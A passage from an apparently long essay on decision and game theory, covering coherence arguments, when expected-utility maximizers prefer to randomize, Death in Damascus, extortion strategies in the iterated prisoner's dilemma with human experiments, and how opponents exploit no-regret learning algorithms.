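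His preferences are still circular, which suggests a difficulty for the policy view. If adversaries reward good policies, and an agent with circular preferences can follow a good policy, then adversaries don't clearly reward coherent preferences. A defender could answer that the agent's policy is coherent even if his preferences aren't, but would then need a way to tell a coherent policy from an incoherent one.

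### Judging an agent by single choices

Single choices don't show whether an agent is coherent. Suppose an observer records the leader's choices without knowing about her commitment. In identical situations, she plays Up about half the time and Down the rest. If each choice reveals a preference, she prefers Up to Down and also Down to Up. She also seems to give up a payoff of one each time she plays Down. The observer will call her inconsistent, although she earns more than twice what she would get by playing Up every time.

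The observer could correct this mistake by keeping the follower from learning anything about the leader's odds. A coherent leader would then have no reason to randomize and would play Up every time, but an agent that accepts one-cent swaps at random would keep paying even when nobody is trying to forecast it. A trader could also offer a player in matching pennies the chance to change sides for a cent before the coins are revealed. If both players are using equilibrium odds, the two sides are worth the same to her, so she has no reason to pay and the trader can't use her random choices as a money pump.

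These tests compare what an agent does across many situations, so they evaluate its policy. But under one way of evaluating policies, every policy passes.

### The objection that coherence excludes nothing

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah shows how to describe any agent as maximizing a utility function. He defines a function U(h, a) that equals 1 if a is the action the agent would take after history h, and 0 if it isn't. The agent gets 1 at every step, and any other policy gets less, so the agent maximizes U.

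The trick works even on the victim of the first money pump, which maximizes a function that assigns 1 to exactly the trades it made. On this description, it wanted the trades more than the three cents, so the trader gave it what it wanted. Grace gives the everyday example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveler has spent money to end up where she started, but the airline hasn't exploited her if she wanted to see Paris.

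Shah was arguing against the idea that a very intelligent AI system must pursue goals, but the same point could undermine the claim that adversaries select for coherence. If every policy is coherent under some description, that claim rules out nothing. This objection applies especially to the policy view, which relies on describing whole policies to count coin tosses and commitments as coherent.

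Shah considers whether this makes the representation theorem empty too. He notes that most of its axioms concern gambles, and that a record of an agent's actions in a world without chance contains no choices between gambles. Such a record only has to fit a consistent ranking, which anyone can construct by ranking what happened above every alternative. Offering an agent gambles over fixed sums of money, as in the Allais experiment, is a stricter test, provided that nobody redefines the outcomes afterward.

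Coin tosses also limit what Shah's method can explain. His utility function favors one action after each history. To describe an agent that tosses a coin between heads and tails as a maximizer, we have to give both sides the same utility. But that function equally fits an agent that always shows heads, so it doesn't capture the randomness that protects the first agent from a predictor. Whether a maximizer could ever strictly prefer the toss is a separate question.

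Grace replies that the objection confuses what is possible with what is likely. Coherence can matter by making some behavior more likely, even if it rules none out. She also argues that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an outsider can invent a flattering description of it.

A creature that twitches on the ground may be maximizing a function that rewards exactly those twitches. But if it has several conflicting urges instead, it has a reason to resolve them, and its behavior will change when it does. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument.

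She expects such changes to be modest. An agent that is undecided about whether a red ball is worth ten or fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a figure like twelve. It is much less likely to start preferring one elaborate sequence of trades that happens to match its past behavior. If she is right, we can predict that pressure toward coherence will produce agents that want roughly what they wanted before and waste less in getting it.

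This seems to be a good answer for agents with definite internal preferences. Grace admits that it isn't clear when an internal mechanism counts as a preference, and that the argument may not apply to a creature that has only tendencies to act. Her distinction between looking coherent and being coherent is hard to apply to such a creature.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but holds that it misses a connection between coherence and goals. One possible connection is that some utility functions are far shorter than the behavior they describe. An opponent who learns that an agent wants money can forecast thousands of its choices, including ones it has never faced. A utility function that lists every twitch doesn't help forecast a twitch that isn't on the list. So the short descriptions that make coherence a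 substantial claim are also the most useful to an exploiter.

Competition judges agents by the resources they gain or lose, which don't depend on how anyone describes the agents. Grace mentions an agent that values a red ball at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and 10 on other days. She says it isn't incoherent and has no obvious reason of its own to change. But a trader can sell it a red ball for 14 blue ones every Tuesday and buy it back for 11 on Wednesday. The agent welcomes each trade and loses three blue balls a week. If it needs blue balls to survive, competition will remove it, however coherent it is. Grace thinks competition probably does push agents to value such resources consistently. That claim has substance, but it applies only to the resources an agent needs to survive and doesn't constrain its other preferences.

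## Can an expected-utility maximizer prefer to randomize?

Tossing a coin protects an agent from being predicted, but expected utility theory seems to give the agent no reason to toss one. Icard gives the example of a driver who comes to a stop sign at an empty crossing. Suppose that stopping costs her 1 unit of time and fuel. If she drives through, there is a 10 percent chance that a patrol officer will see her and impose a fine worth 20 units, so driving through costs 2 units on average. If she lets a fair coin decide, her average cost is

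½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5.

The coin is better than driving through but worse than stopping.

The same holds for any set of options. Suppose the world is in state s with probability P(s), and the agent chooses act a with probability δ(a). Its expected utility is

Σₛ P(s) Σₐ δ(a) U(a, s) = Σₐ δ(a) EU(a),

where EU(a) is the expected utility of act a on its own. The value of a mixture is therefore a weighted average of the values of its acts, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. If the best acts are tied, every mixture of them is tied too. The agent may then toss a coin, but it has no reason to prefer the toss and would not pay a cent for it.

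Ties are also fragile. If an agent in matching pennies thinks the predictor is 51 percent likely to show heads, it should show tails every time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports a similar result by Foster and Young. They added a tiny random amount to each payoff, so the two sides of the coin had exactly equal value with probability zero. Players who maximize expected utility then never randomize, so they can't predict each other while also responding rationally to their predictions.

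### When the odds affect the opponent

The averaging argument assumes that P(s) stays the same whatever odds the agent chooses. This is false if the opponent learns the odds before moving. In matching pennies, such an opponent wins $1 a round from an agent that always shows the same side, but only breaks even against a fair coin. A maximizer that knows this strictly prefers the coin and would pay up to $1 a round for one. Its preference is consistent with expected utility theory because the odds it chooses affect what the opponent does.

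Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, gives an everyday example. A judgmental host offers a guest two cookies, one much larger than the other. He will think she is greedy if she takes the large one and falsely modest if she takes the small one, but he approves of people who toss a coin, so she should toss one. Zollman adds that she would do even better to fake the toss and take the large cookie, so she values the host's belief that she randomized, not the randomness itself.

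### Dicing with Death

The case is harder when the opponent predicts the agent without observing its odds. Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) is about such a case, and Lu's *On Dicing with Death* sets out the story and its payoffs. Death tells a traveler in Damascus that he will come for her tomorrow, either there or in Aleppo. He has already chosen the city by predicting where she will be, and his predictions are very accurate. For a small fee, a merchant offers to toss a coin to decide where she goes. Death can foresee whether she will accept, but not how the coin will land.

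Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo. A causal decision theorist treats x as fixed, so her options are worth

- 10(1 − x) if she goes to Aleppo,
- 10x if she stays in Damascus,
- 5 minus the fee if she uses the coin.

The first two values add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and that city looks better than the coin whatever she believes about Death. But if she picks a city directly, Death will almost certainly be there, while the coin would give her an even chance of avoiding him. An evidential decision theorist takes this into account and pays the merchant.

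Lu defends causal decision theory by asking how Death could foresee every human choice but not a coin toss. Lu argues that once we have an explanation, the intuition in favor of the coin may no longer hold. Schwarz makes a more specific reply in *Dicing with death*. The traveler, like Schwarz's buyer facing the two boxes, may end up exactly undecided, and something other than deliberation must then break the tie. If Death can't foresee how it will break, the traveler gets the benefit of a coin without paying for one.

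| What Death can foresee | Average for an undecided causal agent | Average for an evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The causal agent does better in the first two cases, so the story counts against her only if Death can foresee the tie-break but not the coin. Even there, Schwarz doubts that causal decision theory recommends indecision. An undecided traveler can be certain that she will die, so any definite option looks better than her present state. But once she settles on the coin, going straight to a city looks slightly better because it saves the fee, so no choice is stable. Schwarz suggests that decision theory may give no recommendation here, or may need an extra rule, and he accepts that tossing the coin is best on one natural ranking of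 the unstable options. This is a reasonable defense of the theory, but a traveler who follows the extra rule will survive more often than one who gets no advice.

### Choices that still look best

Ratificationism requires this kind of stability. A choice is *ratifiable* if it has the highest causal expected utility given the beliefs the agent would have on learning that it would make that choice. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) illustrates the idea with matching pennies between players who can predict each other. Choosing heads is evidence that the opponent has foreseen heads, which makes tails look better, so heads is not ratifiable, but flipping a coin is.

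The ratifiable odds need not be even. Suppose Death is a perfect predictor, survival is worth 1,000 and traveling to Aleppo costs 1. If the traveler stays in Damascus with probability q, she expects to find Death there with probability q. Staying is then worth 1,000(1 − q) and leaving is worth 1,000q − 1. These are equal when q is 50.05 percent. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives the same figure, but objects that the traveler knows Death will be wherever she goes, yet calculates her chances as if his location were independent of hers. If Death can predict her actual choice, randomizing at the ratifiable odds does not save her.

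Someone could also make money from her instability. Suppose a causal agent in *Death in Damascus* can buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if she survives. If she gives herself an even chance of surviving, she values the ticket at $5.50 and buys it. After choosing a city, she expects to die, so she sells the ticket back for a cent, and the seller has made 99 cents. If she had chosen the city by flipping a coin that Death couldn't foresee, the ticket would still be worth $5.50 to her, and she would keep it.

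Ratificationism can require an agent to randomize, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to pay to do so. At the ratifiable odds, the options in the mixture are equally good, so even a small fee makes randomizing worse than choosing any of them directly. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) acknowledge in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that the theory also does badly where randomizing is impossible. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied programs that estimate the value of each action and update those estimates from the results. They proved that such a program can settle only on a ratifiable policy, and that in some environments it normally can't settle at all, even though a ratifiable policy exists.

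An agent that evaluates policies in advance has a stronger reason to randomize. Suppose Death predicts the traveler by running a simulation of her that tosses its own, independent coin. If she chooses Aleppo with probability p, she survives when she and the simulation choose different cities, which has probability 2p(1 − p). With survival worth 10, her expected utility is

20p(1 − p).

This is 0 if she always picks the same city and 5 if p is one half. She strictly prefers to randomize and would pay almost 5 for a way to do it. But if the simulation's coin always landed the same way as hers, she would die whatever odds she chose.

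Cooper and colleagues show that even a causal agent can sometimes accept the policy that would have been best to choose in advance, if it thinks it may be the simulation. Their method requires the prediction to change smoothly with the agent's action probabilities, and each copy of the agent to randomize independently. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that compares whole policies directly, including random ones. The paper reports that the agent chose optimally in Death in Damascus and related games, some of which require a mixed strategy. The agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it didn't have to discover that its opponent was responding to its policy.

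### Randomizing with a limited memory

Icard offers two reasons to randomize that don't depend on an opponent seeing the agent's odds. One is that an agent may have to act before it has worked out what to believe. A penalty kicker who has no time to estimate sensibly where the goalkeeper will dive can still flip a coin, which guarantees an even chance of choosing the other side. Flipping the coin is then the best option the kicker has found, even if more thought would have turned up a better one.

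The other reason is limited memory, which can make randomizing strictly better even for an agent with unlimited time to plan. Suppose a coin lands heads either 99 percent or 90 percent of the time, and both possibilities are equally likely. An agent watches the tosses and must guess which bias the coin has, but it can remember only its current guess. The best deterministic method is to guess 99 percent until the first tails and 90 percent from then on. After 100 tosses, this is right about 68 percent of the time. After 500, it is hardly better than chance, because even the 99 percent coin will almost certainly have landed tails at least once.

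A randomizing agent also switches to 90 percent when it sees tails, but after each later head it returns to 99 percent with a probability of about 3 percent. This lets it recover from an unlucky tails, and it is right about 77 percent of the time however long the tosses go on.

This doesn't contradict the averaging argument, because the randomizing agent is not a mixture of deterministic agents with the same memory. If memory is unlimited and the number of possible inputs is finite, then by Kuhn's theorem any randomizing machine behaves like a random choice among deterministic machines, at least one of which must do as well as the average. But after 500 tosses, every deterministic machine with two memory states performs close to chance, so any mixture of them does too. A designer who maximizes expected utility and is limited to two states will strictly prefer the randomizing machine.

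Icard's driver can benefit in the same way. Suppose she will pass 35 stop signs, each with the same risk of a fine, and brake wear makes stopping K times cost 1.1ᴷ units. Her best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through three, at an average cost of about 27.1. She can't follow that plan if she forgets what she did at earlier signs. Always stopping would cost her 28.1, while driving through each sign with probability 10 percent would cost about 27.4 on average, so randomizing recovers most of what she lost by forgetting.

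### Noise or a better rule

The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that for every randomized method there is a better deterministic one that "requires more thinking." Yudkowsky took a similar position in an online debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. *The Power of Noise*, a forum essay that mostly sides with Aaronson, grants that a deterministic rule is always at least as good when the agent knows the probabilities it faces. Yudkowsky accepted that an agent should randomize against a superintelligent adversary, but thought people should name that adversary openly rather than speak of a "worst case."

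The essay replies that the opponent doesn't have to be a superintelligence. Anyone losing at rock-paper-scissors to a slightly better player can stop losing by randomizing. It also describes a trade that needs a lottery. A seller values an item at $800, and a buyer who has only $500 values it at $1,000. If the buyer pays $450 for a 50 percent chance of getting the item, each gains $50 on average. Both can maximize expected utility and still prefer the lottery, because the buyer can't afford an ordinary sale.

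One commenter on the essay pointed out that an agent facing an opponent needs only to be unpredictable to that opponent, which doesn't require true randomness. A poker example that Zollman takes from Richard Bellman and David Blackwell supports this. Two players each put in $1. The first draws a hidden number between 0 and 1, while the second's number, say 0.6, is visible to both. The first player may bet $2, and the second must match the bet or give up the pot. If the first player's number is higher, he should bet. If it is lower, he should bluff one time in three. He can toss a die to decide when to bluff, or he can bluff whenever his number is below 0.2. Even if the second player knows this rule, he can't tell a bluff from a strong hand, because he can't see the first player's number.

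The economist John Harsanyi generalized this idea. If each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways only that player can see, each can have a single best choice in almost every round and still appear to the opponent to be playing a mixed strategy. So Yudkowsky is right that an agent with enough memory and private information can often do without randomness. But Icard's agent with two memory states still needs it, as does an agent whose opponent can see everything except a coin toss.

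### Wanting to flip again

Some decision theories allow an agent to prefer a random mixture of two options to either option alone. Zollman describes a traveler choosing between a short trip with a tight connection and a longer trip. She knows only that the chance of a delay, which would make her miss the connection, is between 20 and 70 percent. Under a rule called Γ-maximin, she judges each option by its lowest expected utility within that range. Suppose the short trip is worth 1 if she makes the connection and 0 if she misses it. The long trip is worth 0.8 if there is a delay and 0.2 if there isn't, since she would then regret the wasted time. The lowest expected utility is 0.30 for the short trip, 0.32 for the long trip, and 0.46 for a fair coin flip between them. She prefers the coin flip because a delay makes the short trip worth less but the long trip worth more, so its expected utility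 varies less with the chance of a delay.

Risk-loving agents can also prefer to randomize. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory lets an agent give good outcomes more or less weight than their probabilities. In one of Zollman's examples, such an agent values two gambles at about 1.4 and 1.8, but values a random choice between them, with nearly even odds, at about 2.4. An agent may also randomize to be fair. A father who can attend only his daughter's softball game or his son's concert may prefer flipping a coin to choosing either one, because the coin gives both children an equal chance.

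Zollman objects that these agents are worse off by their own standards as soon as the coin lands. If the result is the short trip, the traveler's valuation falls from 0.46 to 0.30, and she would like to flip again. She would also rather not learn the result. An expected utility maximizer who tosses a coin to settle a tie has no such regret, because the possible results are equally good.

This regret seems to expose her to a new exploiter. Suppose a travel agent offers the traveler another flip for a fee worth 0.05 to her. Whichever trip she has, the new flip is worth 0.41 after the fee, so she accepts. When the coin lands, she is willing to pay again. If she looks ahead and knows which offer will be the last, she can wait for it and pay only once, but she will still have paid for a flip she already had for free. The travel agent could also flip the coin in private and charge her to keep the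 result secret.

These schemes resemble the money pump built on the Allais paradox because strictly preferring a mixture to each of its components violates the independence axiom, as the Allais preferences do. The schemes also share that pump's weakness, because a traveler who resolves to accept the first toss and does so pays nothing more.

Preferring the mixture may reduce an agent's reward even when nobody exploits it, because Γ-maximin is a very cautious rule. Aryal and colleagues tested their agent, which also plans for the worst case, in worlds where the more rewarding of two options might be a trap. When 99 percent of the worlds were safe, its median shortfall from the best policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs. When 99 percent were dangerous and the Bayesian agent believed that only 1 percent were, the median shortfall was 9.6 for the cautious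 agent and about 610 for the Bayesian agent.

An agent that tosses a coin only to stop an opponent from predicting its choice is not vulnerable to the travel agent's scheme. If the coin sends the traveler to Aleppo and Death can't learn the result, she still has an even chance of escaping and no reason to buy another toss. But Zollman notes that if Death can read her mind after the coin lands, the traveler will want to toss again.

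### Emptying the boxes

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of their Adversarial Offer in which the buyer has a coin whose result the seller can't predict. An ordinary causal buyer never strictly prefers to toss it. If the boxes are tied, he could just as well choose alphabetically, and an extra cent in one box might break the tie. No definite choice is ratifiable, so a ratificationist buyer would toss the coin, and he would make money on average. An opponent may also object to the use of a coin.

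The seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss. She only needs to predict that the buyer will toss the coin, not how it will land, and that decision may be as predictable as any other. Now the toss isn't ratifiable either. If the buyer knows he will toss the coin, he knows the boxes are empty and would rather keep his dollar. But if he knows he will keep his dollar, he expects both boxes to be full and would rather buy one. An ordinary causal buyer may avoid losing money if he thinks the seller has probably predicted a toss, because he then expects empty boxes and declines.

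The seller can get around this by increasing the prize. Suppose the buyer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that she has foreseen a toss and left both boxes empty. In the other 20 percent of cases, he thinks at least one particular box is full at least half the time, so that box has at least a 10 percent chance of being full overall. If the prize is $15, he values the box at $1.50 or more and pays $1 for it. If his 80 percent estimate is accurate and her other forecasts are right three times in four, the box he buys has a 5 percent chance of being full. She then pays out 75 cents on average and makes 25 cents, the same as in the original offer.

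If the seller can watch the buyer, she has a simpler method. She fills the boxes as usual and removes the money if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing now causes the boxes to be empty, so even a causal buyer won't do it. He goes back to choosing a box directly, which makes him predictable again, and he loses an average of 25 cents. The seller never has to remove the money.

The buyer could try to hide that he is randomizing. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) argues that artificial agents can almost always randomize independently in practice, because an adversary would need to know more than the program's source code to predict the result. But someone who reads the code can still see that the program uses a random source. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that a defender who assumes the buyer can hide this too might as well deny that such predictors are possible. An evidential buyer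 doesn't need to hide anything, because he expects empty boxes if he tosses the coin and so declines to buy, as he did without a coin.

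## Are agents exploited because they maximize their own payoff?

The seller of the two boxes has to forecast which box the buyer will take. In a repeated game, an opponent can sometimes profit without forecasting any single move, if the agent keeps adjusting its behavior to earn more. Press and Dyson (2012) describe a simple way to do this in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*.

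In each round of the prisoner's dilemma they studied, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. One player, the extortioner, bases its choice only on the previous round and cooperates with the following probabilities.

| Last round | Her payoff | His payoff | Chance that she cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 9/13 (0.692) |
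| Only she cooperated | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Only he cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/13 (0.538) |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that over a long game these four outcomes make up shares a, b, c and d of the rounds. She cooperates in a + b of them. According to her rule, this share must equal 9/13 of a plus 7/13 of c, so

a + b = (9/13)a + (7/13)c,

or 7c = 4a + 13b. Now count each player's surplus, meaning the average payoff above the 1 that each would get if both always defected. Hers is 2a − b + 4c and his is 2a + 4b − c. Her surplus minus three times his comes to

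7c − 4a − 13b,

which is zero. Her surplus is therefore exactly three times his, whatever he does. He may have a longer memory than she has, or choose his moves by tossing a coin, and the ratio stays the same.

If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so he averages about 1.9 and she about 3.7. If he always defects, she soon stops cooperating and both get 1. Nothing else he can do earns him more than 1.9, so if he wants only to maximize his own payoff, he should always cooperate. Press and Dyson also simulated opponents who changed their behavior in small steps that raised their own scores. When the extortioner claimed five times the opponent's surplus, these opponents all ended up cooperating fully, averaging 1.59 to her 3.94. If she claimed a much larger multiple, they would have almost no reason to cooperate.

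The opponent's preferences are coherent, and he scores more than he would by defecting. His loss is that he gets a smaller share than he would if both players always cooperated, which would give them 3 each. The extortioner resembles the leader who commits to published odds. She would lose nothing by publishing her rule, because her opponent would then see sooner that cooperating raises his score.

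But she has to keep to the rule. If he thinks she might change it, he can refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms, as a responder in the ultimatum game can refuse a low offer. Press and Dyson point out that refusing is futile if she has fixed her rule and "gone to lunch."

### People who refuse

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program. The students didn't know that they faced a program or how long the game would last. Half met an extortionate program, in most cases the one in the table. The other half met a generous program, which always cooperated after the student cooperated and sometimes cooperated after the student defected. Under the strong version of the generous rule, the program's average payoff is three times as far below 3 as the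 other player's.

A person would earn the most against each of the four programs by always cooperating. If everyone had done so, the extortioners would have earned more than the generous programs. But people cooperated only 34.2 percent of the time with extortioners, and 67.7 percent with generous programs. The extortioners outscored their human opponents, as the theory predicts, yet the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extortioners.

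One explanation is that people needed more time to learn, because the programs chose at random and this made the benefit of cooperating hard to see. But this doesn't explain why people cooperated more with the generous programs, because the incentives were similar. Switching from constant defection to constant cooperation raises a person's average by 0.91 against the strong extortioner and by 0.77 against the strong generous program. Hilbe and colleagues favor fairness as an explanation. In the last ten rounds, a third of the extortioners' opponents never cooperated, compared with one person in 30 in the generous group. More than half of the participants said afterward that a wish for equality affected their decisions.

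In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested these explanations on 256 students, using the strong versions of both programs. Some students played 60 rounds and others 500, and only some knew that they were playing a computer. The generous program again earned more against students who didn't know, and its lead was larger after 500 rounds than after 60. When students knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs did about equally well. Extortion earned more only when students knew and played 500 rounds, averaging 2.943 a round compared with 2.263 for generosity.

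Even then, the extortioner's average was slightly below the 3 that constant mutual cooperation yields, but it was still rising and reached 3.127 in the last 60 rounds. The students cooperated with the extortioner 56 percent of the time in the first 100 rounds and 76 percent in the last 100. By the programs' formulas, an average student would have earned about 1.65 a round against the extortioner and 2.75 against the generous program.

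Slow learning can't be the whole explanation, since students who thought they might be facing a person still hadn't given in after 500 rounds. It does seem to play a part when students know they are facing a computer. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, reached a similar conclusion when they reanalyzed data from a repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment. A model in which people learn only to raise their own payoffs did not explain their behavior when earning more meant accepting an unfair result.

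A concern for fairness fits Wang's results well, because people may expect less fairness from a machine. But a student may also refuse a person's terms in the hope of changing that person's behavior, and has less reason to hope that a program will change. Telling students that their opponent is a computer weakens both motives, so the experiment can't separate them. Wang and colleagues ask whether people would treat a human opponent with a fixed strategy as they treat a computer. Testing this could show how much of the refusal is strategic.

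### When refusal pays

Refusing an extortioner's demands can benefit a player if the extortioner is also trying to maximize her payoff. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) describes *unbending* strategies, which make an extortioner's payoff fall as her demands rise. These include the generous strategies.

Suppose the opponent adopts the strong generous program's rule against the extortioner in the table. Each rule fixes a relation between the two players' average payoffs, and together the rules give her 2.5 and him 1.5. Compared with always cooperating, refusing lowers his average by about 0.4 a round and hers by about 1.2. If she reduces her demand from three times his surplus to twice, her average rises to 2.6. As the multiple approaches 1, both averages approach 3. Refusing therefore earns him more than giving in if she turns fair before about 73 percent of the game is over,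 and less if she never does.

Human extortioners may not give in so easily. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) describes an experiment in which pairs of students played 49 rounds against each other. In some pairs, one player was offered an extra €10 for finishing at least 10 percent ahead. Ten of the 18 players with this offer succeeded. Their partners often defected in response to extortion, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. They earned less from the game than generous players in pairs without a bonus, and extortion paid only because of the €10. Nobody seems to have used extortion in the pairs without a bonus.

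Refusal therefore didn't change the behavior of people who had an outside reason to win, but it made extortion unprofitable when they had no such reason. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people do try to extort one another, but that they succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down.

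### When extortioners meet

Extortion also does badly when it becomes common. Two extortioners playing each other end up defecting in every round, so each gets 1. Suppose a population contains only extortioners and players who always cooperate, and they meet at random. A rare extortioner earns about 3.7 while the cooperators earn 3, so extortion spreads. Once extortioners exceed about 44 percent of the population, they earn less than the cooperators. Extortioners can't spread among players who copy their opponent's last move, because those players get 3 with one another and an extortioner gets only 1 against them.

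In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) found that extortion evolves into less coercive behavior, unless extortioners can recognize one another and treat their own kind differently. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found that selection favors generous strategies in all but the smallest populations. A generous player never outscores a direct opponent, but success in a population depends on the average payoff over all encounters.

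McAvoy and colleagues asked whether selection would also favor learners with goals besides their own payoff. They compared selfish learners, which adopt a new strategy only if it raises their own payoff, with fair learners, which aim for both a small gap between the two players' payoffs and a large sum. Fair learners mostly try to narrow the gap when it is large and to raise the sum when the gap is small.

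In one simulated game, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Two selfish learners settled on mutual cooperation in only about 6 percent of simulations and usually ended in mutual defection. When a selfish learner was paired with a fair learner, most pairs ended up cooperating. The fair learner sometimes cooperates even when this lowers its own payoff, and it can give a selfish partner a reason to cooperate by making its own cooperation depend on what the partner does.

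Selfish learning won when learning rules changed about as quickly as strategies, because it exploits a partner that has not finished adjusting. When learning rules changed more slowly, fair learners regularly displaced selfish ones. An agent that maximizes its own payoff at every step can therefore lose to one that doesn't, even when selection depends only on payoffs.

### Learning without regret

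Programs that bid in auctions or set prices often learn from their results, and their opponents may know how they learn. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews the standard way of judging such programs. A learner's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by repeating the best single action in every round, with the opponent's moves unchanged. A learner has *no regret* if its average regret per round shrinks toward zero over a long game, whatever the opponent does. One example is the method of guessing yes or no with weights that fall after each error.

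This comparison holds the opponent's moves fixed, so it ignores how the opponent would have reacted. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates would always have earned more in that round by defecting. A no-regret learner therefore ends up defecting almost always. It can't be extorted, but it and the extortioner each get about 1, so it earns less than a player who gives in to the extortioner.

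In other games, the opponent can exploit the learner's habits. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) ask whether the opponent can get more than a leader who commits to the best possible odds before the other player moves. Under mild conditions, the opponent can get about as much per round against any no-regret learner by playing those odds until the learner finds its best reply.

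The opponent can't get noticeably more per round if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's extra gain is limited by the learner's regret, which becomes negligible per round. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) reports that an opponent can gain the full amount this limit allows against a standard family of learning rules.

With three actions, the opponent can do much better against *mean-based* learners, which rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best action's. Many common learning rules are mean-based. Deng and colleagues give an example in which the opponent chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. The opponent's payoff is listed first, and 0.02 stands for any small amount.

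| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

An opponent that commits to fixed odds can't average more than zero in this game. Suppose instead it plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, while the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far. In the first half, Left builds up a total of 10. In the second half, Left loses 1 a round, so after ten rounds its lead is gone and the learner switches to Right, whose total is zero. Middle would now gain 1 a round, but its total fell 500 behind Right's in the first half and doesn't catch up until the game ends. The opponent gets 2 in each of the last 490 rounds, or an average of 0.98 a round over the whole game.

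Real mean-based learners randomize their choices and shift their odds more gradually, but the result is nearly the same. Randomizing protects a player in matching pennies, but it helps little here because the opponent can control the totals that determine the learner's odds without predicting individual draws.

The learner finishes with about zero, and no single action would have earned it more, so it has no regret. But in the 490 rounds when it chose Right, it could have earned 490 by choosing Middle. *Swap regret* includes this missed gain. For each action, it compares what the learner earned in the rounds when it chose that action with what the best replacement would have earned in those same rounds.

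A learner with no swap regret effectively keeps a separate record for each action. Hartline explains that when such a learner turns to Right, it starts a new record and soon finds that Middle would give a higher payoff. It switches to Middle, and the opponent starts losing 2 per round.

Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent can do noticeably better than the committed leader against a learner with no swap regret. Having no swap regret means that, in the rounds where the learner plays Right, Right is about as good a reply as any other action to the frequencies of the opponent's moves in those rounds. The opponent therefore earns no more in those rounds than a leader who had committed to those frequencies and received that reply. The same is true of the rounds where the learner plays Left or Middle, so the limit applies to the whole game.

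A learner can take a long time to gain this protection. In another of Hartline's examples, an opponent who commits to fixed odds gets nothing, because the learner does slightly better by choosing an action that gives the opponent nothing. If the learner gains 0.01 a round from that choice, a learner that still has an average swap regret of 0.005 may choose the other action half the time. If the other action gives the opponent 1, the opponent gets an average of 0.5 a round, while the learner loses only 0.005.

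### A seller and a learning buyer

Braverman, Mao and colleagues had earlier shown in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017) how a seller can exploit a mean-based learner. Suppose a seller offers one item in each of 1,200 rounds. The item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in the rest. These values average 50 cents, so the items are worth $600 in all. A seller who charged 25 cents every time would make $300, and no other fixed price would earn more.

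The seller instead lets the buyer bid either $1 or nothing. A bid of $1 wins the item, which is free for the first 600 rounds and costs $1 after that. The buyer keeps a running total of its net gain from bidding at each of the three values, and bids at a value as long as that total is positive.

When the item is worth 25 cents, the buyer gains 25 cents each time in the first half and loses 75 cents each time in the second. Its earlier gains cover its losses for 200 rounds, so after round 800 it stops bidding on items worth 25 cents. When the item is worth 50 cents, it gains 50 cents each time in the first half and loses 50 cents each time in the second, so its total reaches zero only at the end and it never stops bidding. It also keeps bidding when the item is worth $1, since it loses nothing on those items in the second half. The seller makes $200 between rounds 601 and 800, when the buyer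 takes every item, and another $200 from the half of the remaining items that the buyer still takes. The total of $400 is $100 more than the best fixed price would bring.

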